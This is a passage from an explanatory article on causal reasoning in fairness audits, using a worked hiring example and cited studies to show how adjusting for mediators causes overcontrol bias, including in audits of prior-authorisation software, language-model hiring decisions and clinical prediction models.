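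They argue that smoking impairs the baby's development, which affects both birth weight and survival. Birth weight would then play the same role as the shift record. It may also be a collider, because unmeasured conditions such as malformations and infections affect both weight and survival. The ratio could therefore have fallen because of both overcontrol bias and endogenous selection bias. The ratio of 2.49 may not be the total effect of smoking either, because that comparison did not adjust for any differences between smokers and other mothers, such as income.

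### Why the data cannot reveal overcontrol

Analysts often judge a regression by how well it fits, which can mislead them when the regression includes a mediator. In the hiring example, observance and upbringing together explain 88% of the variation in scores. Adding the mediator, availability, raises this to 100%, because the regression then contains everything that determines the score. The standard error falls to zero, but the estimate of the total effect is wrong by 0.4. The fit improves because it measures only how well the regression predicts scores, and a mediator can predict them very well.

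A significance test on availability does not help either. It tests whether availability is associated with the score among people with the same observance and upbringing, and many mediators and many confounders have such an association. Some analysts instead keep a variable if adding it changes the coefficient of interest. By that rule, the birth-weight analysis should adjust for birth weight. But as Ho points out, an estimate can shrink after adjustment for a confounder, a mediator, a collider or none of these.

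Suppose instead that availability affects observance, because people who work every weekend stop attending services, and that a rural upbringing directly reduces availability. With effects of −0.8 of upbringing on availability, −0.49 of availability on observance and 0.61 of upbringing on observance, and suitable amounts of noise, this model produces the same variances and covariances as the original. Every linear regression therefore gives the same result in both models. But availability is now a confounder, so the total effect of observance is −0.2, and the regression without availability is the biased one. If the noise is normally distributed, no statistical test on these variables could distinguish the two models. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* likewise describes mediators and confounders as indistinguishable by statistical association.

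Automatic variable selection has the same limitation. Double machine learning, a popular method, can select the variables that predict the outcome and those that predict the exposure, then adjust for both sets. Weekend availability has a correlation of 0.90 with the score and −0.75 with observance, so it would be a strong candidate for both sets. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the data cannot directly show whether every included variable is suitable, so researchers must justify each choice using theory and knowledge of the subject.

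Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, tested double machine learning on simulated data with 1,000 people and 100 candidate variables, ten of them mediators. The method selected mediators as controls, so it estimated the direct effect almost exactly but could not recover the total effect, which a simple regression without controls would have recovered. When unmeasured causes affected both the mediators and the outcome, the estimate of the direct effect was also wrong, at 0.53 below the true value of 1. Even one such mediator among the 100 candidates lowered the estimate by 0.13.

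Hünermund and colleagues also applied the method to the gap between men's and women's wages in six waves of an American survey between 1981 and 2011. The original researchers had left out marital status because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When marital status was available, the method selected it in every wave, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in the original regression. Here too, adjusting for a likely mediator did not move the estimate towards zero. However, the original controls already included occupation, industry and work experience, which a person's sex can affect, so neither estimate is the total effect of sex on wages.

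Dates are more useful than model fit or statistical significance for telling mediators from confounders, because a variable whose value was set before the attribute's cannot be a mediator. Cintron, Glymour and Matthay (2021), in *Time-Varying Confounding*, give a hypothetical example about the effect of housing subsidies on children's cognition. Family income before the subsidy is a confounder, but the subsidy may affect later income, in which case adjusting for later income removes part of the subsidy's effect.

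Researchers seldom set out these distinctions. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* examined 84 reviews and found that only 5% clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and 2% drew causal diagrams. When assessing the quality of the studies they covered, 54% of the reviews formally considered confounding, but only 2% considered overadjustment.

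### An audit of automated prior authorisation

In the United States, health insurers often check that a treatment meets their medical criteria before agreeing to pay for it, a process called prior authorisation. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their company's software for this task. The software reads a patient's clinical documents and recommends either approval or escalation to a human reviewer. They counted a recommendation as an error if it differed from a nurse's decision on the same case.

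The dataset contains 7,166 cases under 27 protocols, the insurers' guidelines for particular treatments. The notes gave a usable record of race in only about 920 cases, of which 164 involved non-white patients. The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients. Selvaraj and colleagues then adjusted this difference for the protocol and for other characteristics:

| Adjusted for | Difference in error rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
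|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.6 | −4.82 to 3.68 |
| protocol | +0.18 | −5.37 to 4.80 |
| protocol and sex | +0.28 | −4.72 to 5.50 |
| protocol and age | +0.11 | −5.01 to 5.69 |
| protocol and socioeconomic status | −0.14 | −5.79 to 4.67 |

The change of sign after adjustment is probably not real. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted figures were calculated by subtracting the groups in the opposite order. If so, +0.28 means a slightly higher error rate for white patients, in line with the unadjusted result. The paper does not give the order of subtraction for the adjusted figures, but its estimates for sex also change sign, from −0.5 to about +0.5, in two of the three main adjusted analyses.

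Selvaraj and colleagues describe the protocol as a source of confounding, because some protocols have higher error rates than others. But any effect between race and protocol would have to run from race to protocol. Race could affect the protocol through the illnesses people develop, the doctors they can see and the treatments those doctors request. The protocol would then be a mediator. Suppose the software makes errors in 4% of requests for scans and 12% of requests for home nursing, whatever the patient's race. If home nursing makes up half of non-white patients' requests and a quarter of white patients' requests, and the rest are for scans, the error rate is 8% for non-white patients and 6% for white patients. Adjusting for the protocol would reduce this two-point gap to zero, although non-white patients would still face a higher error rate.

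Socioeconomic status could also be a consequence of race. The audit uses insurance as a proxy for it, counting commercial and employer plans as high status, and Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and marketplace plans as low. Race can affect employment and income, and therefore insurance. Insurance is only a rough measure of status, so adjusting for insurance could cause partial overcontrol, as with the shift record.

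Age and sex are less likely to be mediators, because race does not change a person's date of birth or sex at birth. Race could still affect the age at which patients need a treatment, which raises the same difficulty as in the intensive-care study.

The status adjustment is also weaker than it appears, because insurance type was missing for 65% of all cases and the main analysis grouped these cases as "Unknown". When Selvaraj and colleagues used only cases with a known status, the adjusted difference was −3.91 points (−12.70 to 4.18). This means more errors for non-white patients if the order of subtraction is reversed. The change from −0.14 could come from the smaller sample, better adjustment or chance.

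The unadjusted difference avoids overcontrol, but it may not be the total effect of race. Region and family background may confound it, and the cases with race recorded may not be typical. The nurses' decisions may also be biased, in which case software that made the same mistakes would appear to make no errors.

The main estimates differ by less than one percentage point, while each confidence interval is at least eight points wide, so we cannot tell from the data whether overcontrol matters here. Selvaraj and colleagues call the result for race inconclusive and calculate that the unadjusted comparison had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point difference. They chose five points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, but the starting error rate is about 7%, so an increase of that size would mean roughly 70% more errors.

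## Estimating the effect on a trained model's score

A common cause can affect a score only through one of the model's inputs, as rural upbringing does through the school record in the hiring example. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw a predictor in the causal graph with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out.

Adjusting for the school record closes the path from upbringing, but it would also cause overcontrol bias if observance affected the record.

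### A common cause that the model does not receive

Suppose that applicants' later job performance depends on observance, availability and upbringing with the same weights as the score in the hiring example, plus some noise. Developers now train a second linear model to predict performance without using the school record. The best-fitting model is:

score = −0.5A + 0.5M

The second model's weight of −0.5 on observance combines the direct effect of observance on performance (−0.2) with the −0.3 that comes from upbringing. The model uses observance partly as a substitute for the missing school record. If an applicant becomes one unit more observant, the model's score falls by 0.5 directly and by another 0.4 through availability.

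| | Job performance | Score with school record | Score without school record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Total effect of observance | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Direct effect of observance | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

For the second model, the raw gap has no confounding bias, because upbringing affects the score only through observance. The confounding bias in the performance data has become a real effect of observance on the score. Someone raised in a city who becomes more observant loses 0.9 points, including 0.3 for a rural upbringing they didn't have.

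Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, under the Standard Fairness Model, the attribute has the same direct, indirect and confounded effects on a score as on the outcome if the score equals the expected outcome given the attribute, all the confounders and all the mediators. The first model meets these conditions and the second does not, so an auditor cannot assume that an effect estimated for the outcome also applies to the score.

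### What the model alone can show

An auditor who has every input and can run the model can calculate the direct effect exactly by editing only the attribute in each applicant's file and averaging the changes in score. In a non-linear model, the changes differ between applicants, so the average depends on which applicants the auditor includes.

This calculation requires no assumptions about what causes what among applicants. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) point out in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that a model's inputs cause its predictions whether or not the model represents real-world causes correctly.

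The total effect does require such assumptions, because the auditor must work out how the other inputs would change. In the hiring example, availability should change along with observance, unless low availability is what makes people observant. The auditor cannot tell which is true from the model's code, and may not be able to tell from the data either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove the related result that data on the attribute, the inputs and the outcome are not in general enough to determine whether the attribute affects an optimal predictor through paths the auditor considers unacceptable.

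In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to remove an attribute's effect from predictions without specifying a causal graph. They trained a neural network to do this on about 1.5 million synthetic causal systems. In all of these systems the attribute has no causes, so the training data included no case like the hiring example, where upbringing affects observance.

A linear model's coefficient on the attribute is the attribute's direct effect on the model's score. This coefficient may be a poor estimate of the direct effect on the outcome, as −0.5 is in the second hiring model.

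Feature attributions have a similar limitation. SHAP, a widely used method, assigns each of the model's inputs a share of the difference between one person's score and the average score. Under the first model, an applicant who is one unit more observant than average and 0.8 units less available, with an average school record, scores 0.6 below average. The version of SHAP that varies each input independently attributes −0.2 to observance and −0.4 to availability. If observance caused the low availability, the −0.4 is also an effect of observance, but an auditor who reads only the attribution for observance will miss it.

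### Models trained without the attribute

Developers often leave a sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs, sometimes because the law requires it. To see what this does, take a simpler version of the hiring example with no upbringing and with observance of variance 1:

M = −0.8A + noise

performance = −0.2A + 0.5M + noise

The noise in M again has variance 1. A model trained on both A and M learns the weights −0.2 and 0.5. A model trained on M alone gives it a weight equal to the covariance of M and performance divided by the variance of M:

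Var(M) = 0.8² + 1 = 1.64

Cov(M, performance) = −0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.98

weight on M = 0.98 / 1.64 ≈ 0.598

This weight is higher than 0.5 because availability is now also a proxy for observance. Raising observance by one unit lowers availability by 0.8, so the total effect on the score is −0.8 × 0.598, or about −0.48.

| | Performance | Score with A as an input | Score without A |
|---|---|---|---|
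| Direct effect | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.48 |
| Total effect | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.48 |

Removing observance from the inputs therefore reduces its total effect on the score by only a fifth. The total effect on the second score is ca + r²b, where r is the correlation between observance and availability. Here r² is 0.39, so 39% of the direct effect b remains, now acting through availability. A stronger correlation would preserve more of it.

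In the full hiring example, which includes upbringing, leaving out observance also gives a total effect of −0.48. The weight on the school record changes from −0.6 to −0.72 because the record helps predict observance.

An auditor who regresses the second score on observance and availability gets a coefficient of exactly zero on observance. Any model that does not receive the attribute would give the same result if the auditor compared people with identical values of every input, because identical inputs produce identical scores. The zero confirms that observance has no direct effect on the score but gives no information about its total effect. Nothing confounds observance and the score in this simpler example, so regressing the score on observance alone gives the correct total effect of −0.48.

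Grabowicz and colleagues give an example in which a clerk sets interest rates using salary and race but ignores the applicant's postcode. A model trained on these decisions without race gives weight to the postcode in proportion to its correlation with race. This weight contributes to the total effect of race on the score only if race affects where people live. If the correlation has another source, such as family history, the postcode contributes to the raw gap but not to the effect.

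### Changing one field or a name

A common audit method is to submit the same application twice with different values of the attribute and compare the scores. The auditor sets the value, so upbringing and other background causes cannot confound the comparison. But the rest of the application stays fixed, so the test measures only the direct effect. For the model trained without observance, the measured effect is zero, although becoming more observant would lower the score by 0.48.

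Résumés seldom state a person's race, so auditors of language models usually change the name. Kilbertus and colleagues treat a name as a proxy, a consequence of the attribute that is easier to intervene on than the attribute itself. A name-swap test measures the effect of the name, including whatever the model associates with it. Names can also suggest social class, and the test cannot separate its effect from that of race.

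Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test of this kind on 14 language models. They created four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

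GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). It gave the two applicants different answers in only 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these differences are not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear difference.

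Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models. There is strong evidence that later models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo, but weaker evidence for a claim about a whole generation, because the study includes no other model from 2023.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 applications in each area with 40 names and made 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, a Black name changed the shortlisting rate by −0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.2) and the average rating on a five-point scale by +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092). Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, an effect at least as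 large as any demographic difference they measured.

These estimates average over the five models, so a difference in one model could be larger. They also use only 12 applications per area, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements.

Swapping names in an experiment removes confounding only if the applications given to each group of names are equally strong, as one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional tests shows. They reworded the instructions and reran only some of the applications, and Black names then appeared to receive ratings 0.32 points lower. But in that subset, Black names were attached to weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording on the racial difference fell to −0.01.

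### How much of the file to change

The measured effect also depends on how many features change along with the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older language models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns and stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Each model estimated a salary as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions received a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

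Keita and colleagues then separated the effect of the wording from that of the names, titles and pronouns. Using 300 of the résumés and four of the models, they paired male names, titles and pronouns with female-coded wording, and female ones with male-coded wording. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Male names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

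An auditor who wants the effect of stated gender alone should use the smaller figure. The larger figure includes one possible consequence of gender, the way people describe themselves, but it is not a total effect, because work history and education stayed fixed and every man received male-coded wording whether or not real male applicants write that way. Leavitt's experiment on accents dealt with a similar problem by weighting each version by how often it occurs among real candidates.

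In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations, using American population surveys so that education, experience, names and home states differ between groups roughly as they do among workers. Language models then scored the résumés. Because qualifications can vary with the attribute, this design allows an estimate of the total effect, which a name-swap test does not.

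Yu and colleagues also split the indirect effect into a part that runs through education and experience and a part that runs through names and addresses. A model may score the same qualification differently depending on the applicant's name, so the size of each part can depend on which one the analyst changes first. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate each part in both orders and average the results.

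The estimates depend on how realistic the generated résumés are. Yu and colleagues assume that first names depend on gender and age, and that only surnames depend on race. Distinctively Black first names are therefore no more common among Black applicants than white ones, which probably understates the effect of race through names. They also draw their applicants from people who already work in each occupation. If race and qualifications both affect who gets hired, restricting the sample this way selects on a collider.

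### Disparity the model inherits and disparity it adds

A score can differ between groups because the outcome differs, or because training created a difference that the outcome does not have. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure the second part by subtraction:

introduced total variation = |gap in the predictions| − |gap in the outcome|

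They define a path-specific introduced effect in the same way, using the effect through a particular path instead of the whole gap. In the simpler hiring example, the model without observance has an introduced total variation of 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12, so it reduces the gap. Its introduced effect through availability is 0.48 − 0.4 = +0.08, so it increases the indirect effect even though it removes the direct one.

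This matters to an auditor who considers weekend availability a legitimate reason for a lower score. Of the second model's effect, 0.08 reflects the penalty for observance itself, which availability's own contribution to performance does not justify. The auditor could miss this because all of the effect runs through availability.

Ashurst and colleagues give an example with a larger added effect. Human reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. A model trained to predict these ratings from the degree alone gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but all of it now comes through the degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' ratings.

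Leaving out the attribute can also widen the gap. Suppose that observance directly improves performance by 0.2 instead of reducing it, and the other numbers stay the same. The total effect of observance on performance is then −0.2, but its total effect on the score of a model trained on availability alone is about −0.32. This model lowers observant applicants' scores for their lower availability without raising those scores for their observance.

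Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving the model the attribute prevents an optimal model from adding to the gap in average outcomes. Their proof covers models trained with common measures of error, such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the expected outcome. It applies to the raw gap, not to the causal effect. For example, the model that receives observance but not the school record has the same −0.9 gap as job performance, yet its total effect is −0.9 instead of −0.6. A real model may also fall short of the optimum, such as when it has too little training data.

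Turning scores into yes-or-no decisions can add disparity even when the scores do not. Plecko and Bareinboim imagine a company that previously hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only applicants' sex predicts these probabilities correctly. If the company then hires everyone who scores above 50%, it will hire every man and no women, and the gap will grow from two percentage points to 100. An audit should therefore state whether it measures the effect on the score or on the decision.

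In data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Plecko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of race on the tool's predictions but no detectable direct effect on actual reoffending. This suggests that the tool added a racial disparity. However, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the COMPAS questionnaire does not include race. If so, the apparent direct effect must come from answers to other questions, which the public data do not include. An auditor who has only some of a model's inputs cannot separate the effect of the attribute itself from effects that run through the missing inputs.

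### A pipeline for health records

*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) compared effects on diagnoses with effects on models' predictions for four diseases. It used the records of about 5.3 million patients at a large urban medical centre and claims from 25 million people covered by Medicaid. Each model predicted which patients with symptoms or conditions related to a disease would later be diagnosed with it.

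They applied the Standard Fairness Model to both the diagnoses and the predictions. They treated other demographic variables and the frequency of health-care visits as confounders, and the rest of the clinical record as the mediator. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. For heart attack and lupus, the attribute is gender, and a positive direct effect means more diagnoses for men. For diabetes and schizophrenia, it is race, and a positive direct effect means more diagnoses for Black patients.

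| Disease | Direct effect, diagnoses | Direct effect, predictions | Indirect effect, diagnoses | Indirect effect, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

For every disease, the direct effect is 2.4 to 24 times as large in the predictions. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without fairness constraints introduce unfair effects in unpredictable ways.

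Part of the increase may come from the threshold that turned each risk score into the yes-or-no prediction used to estimate the effects. It was chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms. For an uncommon disease, such a threshold can flag many more patients than will ever receive the diagnosis. For example, if 2% of women and 3% of men develop a disease, a model might flag 20% of women and 30% of men. The gap would grow from one percentage point to ten, even if the average risk scores were exactly 2% and 3%. Estimating the effects on the risk scores would show how much the models added before the threshold is applied.

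The directions of the indirect effects are also uncertain. In the heart-attack task, the paper interprets a positive value as more diagnoses for people with typically male records. In the diabetes and schizophrenia tasks, it interprets a positive value as more diagnoses for people with typically white records. These interpretations are inconsistent, because men and Black patients have the same position in the calculation. The division between indirect and confounded effects also depends on treating health-care visits as a confounder, but visits are partly a mediator if race or gender affects access to care.

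The most serious problem is that the pipeline estimates nonzero direct effects where the true effect is zero. Kashyap and colleagues also trained models without race or gender as inputs. Changing gender alone changes none of these models' inputs, so its direct effect on their predictions must be zero. Yet the pipeline estimated a direct effect of −8.9 points for lupus (−9.4 to −7.7), more than twice the estimate for the model that did receive gender. For heart attack, the estimate was above 5 points.

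The likely cause is incomplete adjustment for the clinical record. The models for heart attack, lupus and diabetes summarised each patient's history in 768 numbers. In simulations, Kashyap and colleagues found large errors in both direct and indirect effects when there were 500 or more mediators, so they kept only the numbers that best predicted the outcome. If the model also uses the numbers they dropped, any effect of gender through those numbers will appear direct. The estimates could also be wrong if the clinical record reveals a patient's gender so clearly that few men and women have comparable records.

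An auditor with access to these models could compute the direct effects exactly, rather than estimate them from patient data, by rerunning each model with only the gender or race input changed. The direct effects are zero for the models that receive neither input.

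## Choosing when the same input carries both biases

An auditor of the hiring model who lacks the school record still has to decide whether to adjust for weekend availability. The table compares the total effect of −0.6 with the estimates from the four possible regressions of the score on observance.

| Variables adjusted for | Coefficient on observance | Error as an estimate of the total effect |
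|---|---|---|
| none | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| upbringing (U) | −0.6 | 0 |
| availability (M) | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| U and M | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Without the school record, the auditor can run only the first and third regressions. The third comes closer to the total effect because its overcontrol bias of +0.4 and the confounding bias of −0.3 nearly cancel.

This is luck, because the two biases come from different arrows. The confounding bias, gk / (1 + k²), depends on the effects of upbringing, and the overcontrol bias, −ca, depends on the effect of availability. If a rural upbringing lowered the score by 0.2 per unit instead of 0.6, the estimate would be −0.7 without adjusting for availability and −0.3 with the adjustment, so adjusting would triple the error. If a rural upbringing raised the score by 0.6, the estimates would be −0.3 and +0.1, and an auditor who adjusted would report a benefit. In this example,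 adjusting for availability helps only if g is below −0.4. An auditor who knew g and k well enough to check this could subtract the confounding bias from −0.9 and would not need to adjust for availability.

The difference between the two regressions, −0.4, is still useful because it equals the indirect effect. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) explains that an unmeasured common cause of the exposure and the outcome biases the total effect but not the indirect effect. If the employer reruns the model with only the observance field changed, the auditor also learns the direct effect, −0.2. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives the correct total of −0.6 without the school record. This works only because upbringing does not affect availability.

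### When the common cause also affects the mediator

Suppose that people with a rural upbringing often help on a family farm at weekends, and that the hiring model now uses availability alone:

M = aA + dU + noise = −0.8A − 0.6U + noise

score = cM = 0.5M

Observance still lowers the score through availability, and the total effect is ca = −0.4. But upbringing now also affects the score through availability. Adjusting for availability closes both the confounding path and the path through which observance affects the score.

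If the auditor leaves availability out, the slope of the score on observance is c times the slope of availability on observance:

c × (a + dk / (1 + k²)) = 0.5 × (−0.8 − 0.3) = −0.55

The error is cdk / (1 + k²) = −0.15. If the auditor includes availability, the coefficient on observance is 0 because availability completely determines the score, so the error is −ca = +0.4.

Leaving availability out is the better choice when |cdk / (1 + k²)| is smaller than |ca|. Both sides contain c, so the rule simplifies to:

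leave M out if |dk / (1 + k²)| < |a|

Here 0.3 is less than 0.8, so the auditor should leave availability out. The table shows how the choice depends on the effect of upbringing on availability, with everything else unchanged.

| Effect of upbringing on availability (d) | M left out | M included | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | M left out |
| −0.6 | −0.55 | 0 | M left out |
| −1.6 | −0.8 | 0 | equal |
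| −2.4 | −1.0 | 0 | M included |
| +2.4 | +0.2 | 0 | M included |

The auditor can observe the slope of availability on observance, and the rule compares the two parts of that slope. In the example, the slope is −1.1, of which observance causes −0.8 and upbringing accounts for −0.3. If the two parts have the same sign, the auditor should leave availability out when observance causes more than half of the slope. If they have opposite signs, the slope takes the sign of the larger part, so the auditor should leave availability out when the slope has the same sign as the effect of observance on availability. In both cases, the auditor can apply the rule without knowing how heavily the model weights availability, but needs an opinion about what causes the association.

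With the variances in this example, k / (1 + k²) is at most 1/2, so including availability can be better only if upbringing affects availability more than twice as strongly as observance does.

Even then, the coefficient would be 0 whatever the total effect, so including availability amounts to guessing that observance has no effect.

Detommaso and colleagues examine the same choice in a non-linear model, where the better option changes with the value of the attribute. The same happens in the hiring example if becoming slightly more observant reduces availability a little for people who are not very observant and much more for people who already are. Suppose the loss per unit of observance is 0.8 at the average level, doubling with each unit above it and halving with each unit below. The auditor fits a curve and reads off its slope at four levels of observance.

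| Observance | True effect | M left out | M included | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.1 | −0.25 | 0 | M included |
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.35 | 0 | M left out |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.55 | 0 | M left out |
| +1 | −0.8 | −0.95 | 0 | M left out |

The confounding bias is −0.15 at every level, but the overcontrol bias grows with the effect. No single regression is best for all applicants.

### When the common cause also affects the score directly

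The usual advice is to avoid adjusting for anything the exposure might have affected. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls such adjustment "almost always a bad idea".

Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust? When a "Confounder" Is Only Measured After Exposure*, examined whether there are exceptions. In their linear model, an unmeasured common cause affects the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. In the symbols of the hiring example, with all noise variances equal to 1, the two estimates are:

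M left out: b + ca + k(g + dc) / (1 + k²)

M included: b + g(k − ad) / (1 + k² + d²)

Returning to the original score equation, with b = −0.2, c = 0.5 and g = −0.6, but keeping d = −0.6, the total effect is −0.6 and the estimates are:

M left out: −0.6 + (−0.6 − 0.3) / 2 = −1.05

M included: −0.2 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.48) / 2.36 ≈ −0.33

The error is −0.45 without adjusting for availability and about +0.27 with it, so adjusting is now the better choice, although upbringing affects availability no more strongly than before. Availability has become a partial proxy for upbringing, which also lowers the score in other ways. Adjusting for availability reduces the confounding bias from −0.45 to −0.13 but adds an overcontrol bias of +0.4.

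An auditor who calculated the two biases separately and added them would have expected a total bias of −0.05. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) warns against this because biases do not always act independently or in the same direction. It recommends a single estimate that corrects for all of them together.

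The term ad in the second formula arises because availability is a collider. Observance and a rural upbringing both reduce availability, so among equally available applicants, the more observant ones tend to have less rural upbringings than they otherwise would. This weakens the original association between observance and upbringing. If a rural upbringing increased availability by 0.6 instead of reducing it, adjusting for availability would strengthen the association, and the remaining confounding bias would be −0.38 rather than −0.13.

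Groenwold and colleagues also allow for a second unmeasured variable that affects the mediator and the outcome but not the exposure. In the hiring example, this variable could be a long illness that reduces both availability and school grades. If the illness changes availability by p and the score by q, and upbringing causes no confounding, adjusting for availability adds an error of −apq / (1 + p²). This error is only +0.03 when p and q are both −0.2, but +0.21 when both are −0.6, which would hide more of the harm.

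### Calculations with realistic variables

In a numerical example, Groenwold and colleagues suppose that an exposure raises a mediator by 0.4, which raises the outcome by 0.7 per unit, so the total effect is 0.28. One unmeasured cause raises the exposure, mediator and outcome by 0.3 each, and another raises the mediator and outcome by 0.2 each. The estimate of the total effect is 0.14 too high if the mediator is left out and 0.25 too low if it is included.

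They then calculated both errors for 78,125 combinations of effects between 0 and 1, with no direct effect of the exposure. Adjusting tended to do worse as the indirect effect grew. It tended to do better when the common cause strongly affected the exposure and the outcome, though some of those combinations still produced large negative errors. Neither option was generally unbiased. The exercise does not cover cases like the hiring example, where some effects are negative.

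Their first applied example is a study of neuroticism and mortality. People's ratings of their own health may reflect both their neuroticism and their actual health, which the researchers did not measure. Groenwold and colleagues assume that actual health affects mortality but the rating does not, so adjusting for the rating removes no indirect effect. With plausible values for the other arrows, the bias is 0.08 without the rating and −0.03 with it. This result depends on the signs of those values, and adjusting for the rating increases the bias when they instead assume that neuroticism and better health both raise the rating and that better health lowers neuroticism and mortality.

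The second example is a study of the effect of glycated haemoglobin on blood pressure, which measured body mass index two months after the haemoglobin. Earlier body mass index affects both glycated haemoglobin and blood pressure, and the later measurement may be partly a result of the haemoglobin level. A hypothetical reader of the study chooses ten possible values for each of five arrows in the causal diagram, which makes 100,000 combinations. Adjusting for the later body mass index gave a smaller error than not adjusting in 82.7% of them.

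That figure is the share of combinations within the ranges the reader chose, not the probability that adjusting is right. The calculation appears to contain a mistake. For one combination, the paper reports an error of about 0.13 from leaving out body mass index, but its formula gives 0.28. The lower figure omits the path from earlier body mass index through the later measurement to blood pressure. If the other combinations have the same omission, adjusting was the better choice more often than reported.

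The third example uses real data on a confounder measured before and after the exposure. Groenwold and colleagues estimated the effect of reading skill in the first year of school on reading skill two years later, using 132 children in the control group of a trial. The confounder is phonological skill, the ability to work with the sounds in words, which researchers tested in the first and second years.

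| Adjusted for age, sex and | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| first-year phonological skill | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| nothing else | 0.74 | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| second-year phonological skill | 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.88 |

If 0.70 is correct, leaving phonological skill out gives an error of 0.04, and using the later test gives an error of −0.07. The formulas give the same errors, but this is a weak test because the formulas' inputs come from the same data. The differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and the first-year adjustment may miss other common causes, such as help at home.

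Groenwold and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence that adjusting for variables measured after the exposure is advantageous. Their examples show only that the order of measurement alone does not determine which estimate has the smaller error. An auditor who wants to adjust for a mediator to reduce error needs another source for estimates of the arrows' strengths, and formal sensitivity analysis can then show how much the answer depends on those estimates.

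### Measuring the common cause

The auditor can avoid the choice by obtaining the school record and adjusting only for upbringing. This adjustment gives the total effect even if upbringing also affects availability.

A proxy for upbringing may be easier to obtain, but it should be something that observance does not affect, such as the population density of an applicant's childhood district. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) uses two kinds of proxy. One must be related to the treatment only through the confounders, and the other to the outcome only through the confounders. Weekend availability satisfies neither condition, because observance changes it and it changes the score, so it cannot serve as an ordinary proxy for upbringing, however strongly the two are correlated.

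An auditor with access to the model can also reduce the bias without measuring upbringing. In the example with estimates of −1.05 and −0.33, rerunning the model gives the direct effect of −0.2 and the weight of 0.5 on availability. Multiplying that weight by the observed slope of availability on observance, −1.1, gives an indirect effect of −0.55, for a total of −0.75. The remaining error of −0.15 comes entirely from the effect of upbringing on availability. Upbringing's other effects on the score don't bias this estimate, because it doesn't use the association between observance and the score.

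### Using an earlier measurement

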